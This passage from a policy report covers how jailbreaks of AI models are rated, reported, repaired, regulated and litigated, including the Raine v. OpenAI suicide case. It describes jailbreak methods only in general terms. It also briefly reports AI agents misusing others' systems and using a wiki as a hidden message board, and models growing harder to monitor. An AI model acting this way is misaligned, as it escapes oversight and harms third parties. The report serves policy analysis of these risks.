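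In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for the industry. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, which is unsurprising because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all belong to the Forum. OpenAI and Meta belong to it too, so the Forum's version probably has a better chance of becoming a common standard than a scale that carries Anthropic's name. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, instead rates a technique as more severe the more models and vendors it defeats.

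Suppose someone publishes a prompt that makes ten companies' models write tutorial-level attacks. This is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. It would score low on CNAS's unlocks axis and high on its diffusion axis, but CNAS gives no formula for combining them, so officials would have to decide which matters more. Its 0DIN score would be higher because it works on ten companies' models. Anthropic's rating is the most sensible basis for deciding whether to take a model offline, because attackers gain nothing from the prompt. But a technique that defeats ten sets of safeguards may well work on harder requests, so 0DIN's score is a better guide to what testers should investigate next.

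CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for rating jailbreaks. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and variants of it, try it on other companies' models, rate it, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Depending on the rating, the response could be to repair the one jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, restrict access to verified users or, at the extreme, end public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems.

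With this process in place, officials would have tried Amazon's technique on other models before deciding what to do about Fable 5. Instead, Anthropic published that comparison 18 days after the order. But CNAS sets no deadlines, and officials who have heard from six companies within a day may not wait two weeks for a careful assessment. The process would also let two agencies decide when a researcher may publish. Developers may doubt that the NSA is neutral after the reports that it wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out.

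### What software security learned from its scores

Security teams have rated software flaws for nearly two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw itself, is based on the worst case and stays the same over time. FIRST, the organisation that owns CVSS, strongly recommends in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that users combine this score with information about current threats and their own systems.

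Many organisations used the CVSS base score alone to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random. A newer score, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to the newsletter, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC.

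Log4Shell shows how far such scores can diverge. Its CVSS score is 10. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, its EPSS score was still 0.976 in February 2024, more than two years after its discovery, which means attackers were almost certain to use it in the following month. Yet a jailbreak that gets a model to find it is rated CJS-0. All three ratings are reasonable. CJS-0 means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to a danger that may still be serious, so a legislator would be mistaken to read it as "harmless".

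The capability axis in Anthropic's scale changes as other tools improve, which avoids one weakness of CVSS. But none of the scale's axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, a weakness it shares with CVSS. Resilient Cyber adds that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can control a company's production systems, even if the same technique works on both.

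The developer of a hosted model is better placed than a software company to find out how an attack is being used. It can search its stored conversations for a jailbreak technique, count the accounts that have tried it, and see what they tried it for. A repair deadline based on both severity and that count would be much better than one based on severity alone, though the count would miss customers whose conversations the developer doesn't keep.

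CVSS also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual ratings behind it, so that others can see how it was reached, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The same rule for jailbreaks would expose a developer that routinely gave itself low scores for capability gain. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would go further and move the scale to an independent body, ideally the group developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that group, but that doesn't weaken the objection to companies grading their own models.

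### Where a finder can report

A rating is useful only if the developer learns of the jailbreak, and many people who find one have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the reporting channels from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments.

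Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for jailbreaks that get their models to help with weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biology questions, up from $15,000 in the bounty that tested its first classifiers. Accepted applicants get free access to a model with the current classifiers and can report jailbreaks at any time. Anthropic grades the reports by an internal rubric. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has repaired it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

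A published jailbreak helps criminals until the developer repairs it, which is a good reason for secrecy before the repair. It doesn't justify secrecy afterwards, or a ban on warning another company whose model has the same weakness. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it to each of them.

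After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic set up a much more open channel for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of that model through HackerOne, a platform for such reports, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, rather than any difference in risk, made the company more open about hacking than about biological weapons.

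The open channel pays nothing, which may matter because Anthropic itself has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak and has no well-paid legal outlet might sell it on the black market. Anthropic's $35,000 bounty is more than the entire budget of the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe, so a finder would need several such buyers, or one richer one, to earn more by selling. Someone who reports a cyber jailbreak receives only credit, so any sale would pay more.

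Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google argues that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique, and had no assurance that anyone would act. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't establish how the company treats every report, but any working system should have caught this one.

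Some people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media instead of reporting them to the developer. Others may say nothing, partly because testing a model without permission breaks the developer's rules and may carry legal risk.

### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes at once. Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. The agreements should also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their grading rubrics and ideally allow an appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies should also regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and repairs.

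In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would take reports from anyone, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Companies would have a limited time to make repairs before the finder could publish. The clearing house would also pay bounties from a fund financed by the developers, and publish figures on how often each model was jailbroken and how long each repair took.

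The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it works only if developers choose to take part. An embargo works best when a repair closes the flaw for good, because the finder can then publish safely. Jailbreaks fit this process less well than software flaws do, because a detailed description may still help attackers find a variant after a jailbreak is repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's limit to general terms is therefore important.

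Developers already exchange some of this information in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a March 2025 agreement under which its six members share jailbreaks, among other things. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures. SpaceXAI isn't among the six, and its Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's July test.

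The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange can create a legal duty to report. It would require reports only for serious, precisely defined incidents and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members would benefit from having fewer duties, but limiting the number of reports is also sensible. Contestants in a public red-teaming contest like Gray Swan's get past safeguards many thousands of times, and an agency that received a separate report on each success would struggle to identify the dangerous ones. A severity threshold would solve much of this problem if someone other than the developer could check the rating.

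### Making the repair

A developer usually repairs a jailbreak by retraining a filter. Staff first reproduce the reported technique, then have a model write many variations on it with different requests and wording. They label these as harmful, add harmless requests that look similar, and train the filter on both. The developer then checks how many attacks the new filter stops and how much ordinary traffic it refuses.

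The variations are meant to let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, which researchers call rapid response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite such methods against Google's claim that repairs need long-term work. The Fable 5 case partly supports them, since within three weeks Anthropic had a filter that stopped over 99% of attempts using Amazon's technique. Google is still right about the underlying weakness, because the next technique may share nothing with the examples in the training data.

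Blocking the reported technique is weak evidence that a repair will block close variants. Suppose a repaired filter stops 99% of attempts with the original wording but only 80% of attempts with new variants. An attacker would then need about 100 attempts on average with the original wording, but about five with variants. The best test of a repair therefore uses variants that the developer didn't train on, preferably written by someone else. CNAS's proposal that government testers reproduce variants of each attack would supply such variants.

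Each repair can also block more harmless requests. If one repair raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.02 percentage points, a service that receives 100 million of them a month would block 20,000 more. If 25 such repairs each blocked different requests, they would raise the rate by half a percentage point, ten times the rate Anthropic measured for its best filter design. A developer can later reverse some of this increase, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August. It makes sense to block broadly while a dangerous technique is circulating, then narrow the filter once there is time to collect better examples.

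Because a repair also blocks some legitimate requests, severity should decide whether to make it at all. Blocking a CJS-0 jailbreak doesn't hinder attackers, who have other tools, but legitimate users lose answers every day. By that reasoning, Anthropic might never have retrained Fable 5's filter over Amazon's finding if the government hadn't forced the model offline. Stopping a jailbreak at CJS-3 or CJS-4 may justify tens of thousands of extra refusals. If the filter can't be ready within days, restricting the model to verified users in the meantime would do less damage than a full shutdown.

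Repairs also don't automatically carry over to the next model. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Software companies guard against old flaws returning by keeping a test for each flaw they fix and running all the tests before each release. A model developer could do the same with reported jailbreaks, and the check would take little effort because the developer already has the prompts.

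## What laws, codes and standards require of safeguards

Developers mostly decide for themselves how to rate, publish and retest jailbreaks, but several governments now impose duties on them. Most of these rules require a developer to assess risks, write down what it will do about them and report what goes wrong, and none requires it to stop every jailbreak. The EU also requires safeguards to be robust enough for the risk, and China sets a pass mark on a fixed set of questions.

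| Rule | Start date | What it requires | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, with safeguards that withstand attack well enough | Process and reasonable care |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | December 2027 or August 2028 | Make high-risk systems resilient to outside attack | Reasonable care, worded partly as an outcome |
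| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents | Process |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with more detail and faster reports | Process |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Process |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | Process, voluntary |
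| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | November 2025 | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions | Outcome, on a fixed test |

### "Sufficiently robust" in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The usual threshold is $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in training. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for the developers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties don't specify whether a filter that stops 95% of attacks is good enough.

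The Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can follow it to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while the developer of Grok signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. The leading Chinese developers have not signed either.

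Under Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure gives two examples of such pressure, jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. It lists possible safeguards, including filtering training data, filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. It does not specify how often attacks may succeed, or how many hours or how much money a successful attack must take.

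Whether safeguards are sufficient depends on risk criteria the developer sets beforehand. Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and justifies which risks it will accept. It must leave a margin for error that allows for attackers getting round the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may release the model or keep it on the market only if the remaining risk is acceptable by those criteria. If a new jailbreak makes the risk unacceptable, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and, as necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

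Measure 5.1 is therefore a reasonable-care duty, but the developer has a large say in how much care is reasonable. CSET sees some protection in requiring developers to set their criteria in advance, which stops them from loosening the criteria just before a launch. Developers can still revise them later, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that each revision needs a documented reason.

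Anthropic and OpenAI could probably comply for their hosted models. They already use most of the safeguards on the list, and a universal jailbreak that takes government experts six hours does not by itself show that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Compliance is less certain for Grok 4.5, which was far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's July test. The code would allow its developer to argue that the model adds little to what criminals can do without it. Without evidence of this, it would be difficult to call its safeguards sufficient when competitors have done so much better.

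Open-weight models are even harder to protect against misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the usual safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires developers to take account of how they release a model, so the developer of a very capable open model would have to show that it is acceptably safe even after an attacker has retrained it. In practice, that means showing that the model lacks the dangerous abilities.

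### What the AI Office can find out

The AI Office learns about safeguards mainly from the developer. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory sends the office a report that justifies accepting the risks. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This nearly requires developers to say in advance what evidence would defeat their safety case, although they could comply by naming a vague condition, such as a significant loss of robustness.

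According to METR, signatories to the code should normally engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and the code recommends giving those evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. SecureBio had about fifteen business days of access before it delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can compare this version with the released one to measure how much the safeguards contribute. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

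That rule seems to conflict with Anthropic's bounty for biology jailbreaks, whose participants may not publish their findings without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. The code protects evaluators who were given access by a developer for this kind of monitoring, and it is unclear whether that includes bounty participants. If it does, Anthropic would need to argue that even an old biology jailbreak is too dangerous to describe.

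The duty to report incidents will reveal few jailbreaks. Signatories of the code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak and tells only the developer has caused none of these incidents. The code mentions bug bounties and records of broken usage restrictions only as examples of ways to monitor a model.

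The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this restriction because it limits outside scrutiny.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

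According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can now demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking a substantive rule, giving a misleading answer or refusing access.

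Before ordering a remedy, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. Anthropic had no comparable process in June, when the US government took Fable 5 offline within hours. The European procedure gives officials time to find out whether a jailbreak is serious, but it could be too slow if the jailbreak is dangerous.

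The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Cornelißen, they went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

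Attention then moved to AI agents that had attacked or misused other people's systems. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report. The Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when this one had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

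By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

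These cases concern models that acted in ways nobody had authorised, not jailbreaks. They show that the Commission will ask questions and threaten a recall, but it has yet to explain what "sufficiently robust" means for jailbreaks. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. The Commission already has the legal power to do this but is short of testers and equipment.

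### High-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets access to essential services. These must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they are used or what they produce. The same paragraph requires technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which makes the duty closer to reasonable care than to a duty to achieve a particular outcome.

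The wording fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to get a better score is an outsider interfering with the employer's system. A recruiter who jailbreaks the same system is an authorised user, and it is debatable whether the recruiter counts as a third party. The paragraph does not cover a general chatbot unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

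Critics object that nobody knows how to comply when a high-risk system relies on a language model. The objection is strong if "resilient" means that no attack succeeds, since no known defence achieves that. If the word means something weaker, a company could try to comply by limiting what the model can decide, keeping applicants' text separate from instructions, testing the system against known attacks and having a person check doubtful results. But there is no agreed standard for how much of this is enough, so even a careful company cannot be confident that a regulator would accept its choices.

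An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15(5), which would otherwise have applied from 2 August, so nobody has yet had to defend a safeguard under that article. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as toys.

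### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to METR's summary, the law covers harm caused by weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and models that carry out cyberattacks or other serious crimes autonomously. It might therefore not cover a case in which a criminal used a jailbroken model for advice and did the hacking personally, even if the damage was enormous.

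A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside evaluators and protects its model weights. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report on its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI.

These are all process duties, and any well-organised developer can comply. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's "sufficiently robust" standard for safeguards. A company with weak safeguards could still obey the law if it described them honestly in its framework and promised nothing better.

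California finds out about breaches from published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injuries caused by a loss of control or by stolen weights, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. Neither Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 nor the universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5 fits any of these descriptions, so the state could learn of either only if someone volunteered the information.

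The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect whether such a company delayed a launch, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety promises might do more damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR describes it as very similar to SB 53, the main differences being that frameworks must contain more detail and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to a disaster, but it does not extend the reporting requirement to jailbreaks that have not yet hurt anyone.

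Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company. The auditor checks whether the developer published its framework and reports and followed its own procedures. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

An audit under the Illinois law could expose a company that skipped a test after promising to test its filters before every release. It would not reveal that the filters were easy to break, because the law does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The audit provides better evidence of whether developers keep their promises, so its value depends heavily on what they promise.

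### How much the frameworks promise

In July 2025 CSET cited assessments that found almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. Another review found that fewer than half of the companies it covered reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both findings predate SB 53 and the Code of Practice, so current frameworks may well be better.

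Anthropic's promise of robustness leaves the company a lot of room, because it interprets robustness as putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company with several filters and a bounty programme had broken such a promise. Compliance would be easier to check if a framework promised, for example, to limit a model to verified users within 48 hours if an outside tester found a universal jailbreak in under ten hours of work. Anyone with the tester's report and the date on which access was limited could check whether the company had complied.

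Making frameworks binding gives companies a reason to avoid numerical commitments, because a developer that commits to a number risks a fine if it misses, while a competitor with a vaguer text does not. New York's demand for more detail and the EU's demand for measurable tiers of risk counter this incentive. But the EU's tiers mainly describe what a model can do, so a developer could define exactly when a model becomes dangerous in biology and still say very little about how hard its safeguards would then have to be to break.

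### Federal promises

The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. The executive order of 2 June 2026 covers government testing, and on 29 September companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

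All of these companies can comply, because they can hire an auditor without having to stop any particular attack. Awkwardly, they must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Those standards will determine whether the audits reveal anything about jailbreaks. If the standards require auditors to commission attacks on the safeguards, the Accord could produce better evidence than the three state laws. If they cover only procedures, the Accord will largely duplicate what Illinois requires from 2028.

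Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine of its own, but the companies know the Commerce Department could shut down another model as it did Fable 5. That threat may be more effective than California's $1 million fine, though it is much less predictable.

### China's pass mark

China is the only one of these jurisdictions to set a numerical benchmark for refusals. Its standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard (GB/T), but it supports the official registration of services that can influence public opinion, so companies that want to offer a public chatbot have a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that helped draft it.

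A tester starts with two collections of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, and draws at least 300 questions at random from each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. In a separate test, at least 90% of its answers to 1,000 or more questions must be free of 31 listed risks. Those who maintain the collections must update them at least once a month.

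Testing both kinds of question is sensible because a model that refused everything would fail. The permitted questions must cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture, religion, gender and health, where a cautious developer might otherwise block whole topics. But the standard does not require questions about chemistry or computer security, so the tests could miss false positives that affect scientists and security engineers.

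The forbidden questions cover 17 risks that reflect the Chinese government's priorities, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination by age or occupation. The list includes terrorism and threats to national security, but has no separate category for help with biological weapons or hacking. A high score mostly shows that a model avoids content the government prohibits, and is much weaker evidence of how the model handles the dangers that concern the EU and California.

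Developers can meet this outcome duty because it tolerates some failures and fixes the test in advance. With 300 questions, 15 failures are allowed. A model that would refuse 97% of such questions passes about 98% of the time, and one that would refuse 93% passes about one time in ten. The test therefore separates good models from mediocre ones fairly well, as long as attackers' prompts resemble the test questions.

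A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one subject. Each of the 17 risks needs at least 20 questions, which is 4% of a collection of 500. Suppose a model answers all 20 questions in one category and refuses all the others. A random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of the questions it answers, and the model will pass the test about 95% of the time. A separate minimum refusal rate for each category would correct this with little extra effort.

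The larger problem is that an adaptive attacker keeps trying after a refusal and can disguise a forbidden question, while the pass mark only measures whether a model refuses the question when it is recognisable. In FAR.AI's test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all direct requests but complied with nearly all of them under the most effective attack. If it did as well on the standard's questions as on those direct requests, it would pass easily despite this vulnerability.

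Developers can also prepare for the test, since the standard suggests they keep a set of questions that draw out risky answers and use it to improve the model. Monthly updates to the official questions make preparation harder only if the new questions differ in kind from the old.

Other parts of the standard address attackers by requiring providers to monitor requests for malicious input and to announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. But the assessor checks the monitoring duty by reading the provider's documents and logs, not by attacking the model, so a provider could pass with a well-documented detector that misses most jailbreaks.

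A service that misses any of the required results on refusals and content fails that part of the assessment, which could delay its registration. It is unclear how strictly officials apply this. The American editors of the English translation doubt that the more stringent requirements are enforceable, because developers in China compete fiercely and release models rapidly. The standard covers services offered to the public, so it does little about published weights. A company's chatbot can pass the test while people elsewhere download the underlying model and train it to stop refusing.

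## Who is liable when a restriction is circumvented

Regulators enforce the AI Act and the state laws, and the fines don't go to victims. A person harmed after a jailbreak usually has to sue for compensation, under civil liability rules much older than language models. The possible defendants are the developer that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, and the user who got past the safeguards. Users are responsible for crimes they commit with a jailbroken model. But the user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so victims have good reason to sue the companies.

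### Negligence and defective design

Negligence concerns conduct. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. On the usual modern reading, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

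where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. Suppose that a second classifier would cost a developer $2 million a year, counting the harmless requests it blocks, and would lower the yearly chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. If most attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model, the classifier might lower the chance by only a tenth of a point. It would then prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and a careful company could leave it out.

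Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. California courts have used two tests for design defects since *Barker v. Lull* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect when they use it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, the jury considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

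Disputes over a jailbreak are likely to depend on whether the company could foresee the circumvention and whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. Circumvention in general is easy to foresee, since government testers have got past the safeguards of every system they tried, so a developer would do better to argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular technique. Much depends on how broadly the court describes the event. If the court asks only whether somebody would get past the safeguards, the answer is almost always yes, and the case depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost.

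Claimants now have some evidence that a safer design was already on sale, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks far better than Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's July test. The developer of a weaker model could reply that its competitors' filters block a lot of legitimate work, which counts as a drawback under negligence law and under California's second test.

The deploying company's liability depends on what it changed. If a company builds a homework app on a hosted model, switches off an optional filter because it blocks too many biology questions, and a pupil then gets dangerous instructions, the company is the obvious defendant because it chose to remove the filter. If it kept every safeguard and the pupil used a jailbreak that worked on the underlying model everywhere, the developer was better placed to prevent the harm. A contract between the two companies can decide which of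 them finally pays, but it can't take away the pupil's claim. *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, similarly argues that whoever removes a model's safeguards should be liable instead of the model's original provider.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for claims including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan.

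OpenAI denied responsibility. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it blamed any harm, in whole or in part, on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, the company said he broke its rules against using the service without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, Storyboard18 reports.

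The claim that this use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence. OpenAI had a rule against bypassing safeguards because it expected people to try, and its rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that it knew some users would. Soon after the parents sued, OpenAI wrote publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That statement doesn't prove what the company knew in April, but it suggests that the failure was a known type of weakness.

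Adam's breach of the terms of service doesn't by itself defeat his parents' claims, because they are suing over an unsafe product rather than a broken contract. California law also lets minors cancel most contracts they make. The breach is more useful to OpenAI as evidence that Adam was partly at fault, since California courts can reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame. A jury may hesitate to assign much blame to a distressed teenager, however. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, because courts have traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as an independent act that relieves others of responsibility.

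The parents' strongest evidence on safer design may come from OpenAI's own monitoring. By their count, the system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The law firm Tyson & Mendes highlights the allegation that OpenAI had the technical means to detect such a crisis and intervene but didn't use them. If so, OpenAI could have built a safer design without new technology by connecting its existing detector to a mechanism that ended the conversation or alerted a person. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals doesn't rebut this, because a safeguard can recommend help many times and still let the dangerous conversation continue.

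A flag that nobody acted on looks worse in court than no flag, so using such flags as evidence could discourage companies from monitoring. Courts can limit this problem by also treating a failure to monitor as negligent.

Courts usually exclude ideas and information from product liability, so it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is easy to classify as a matter of design, but a harmful answer is harder to classify because the complaint is partly about its content.

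Many more claims against OpenAI have followed. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the states' accusations resemble the claims about teenagers' social media use that Meta settled in August.

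### The EU's new product rules

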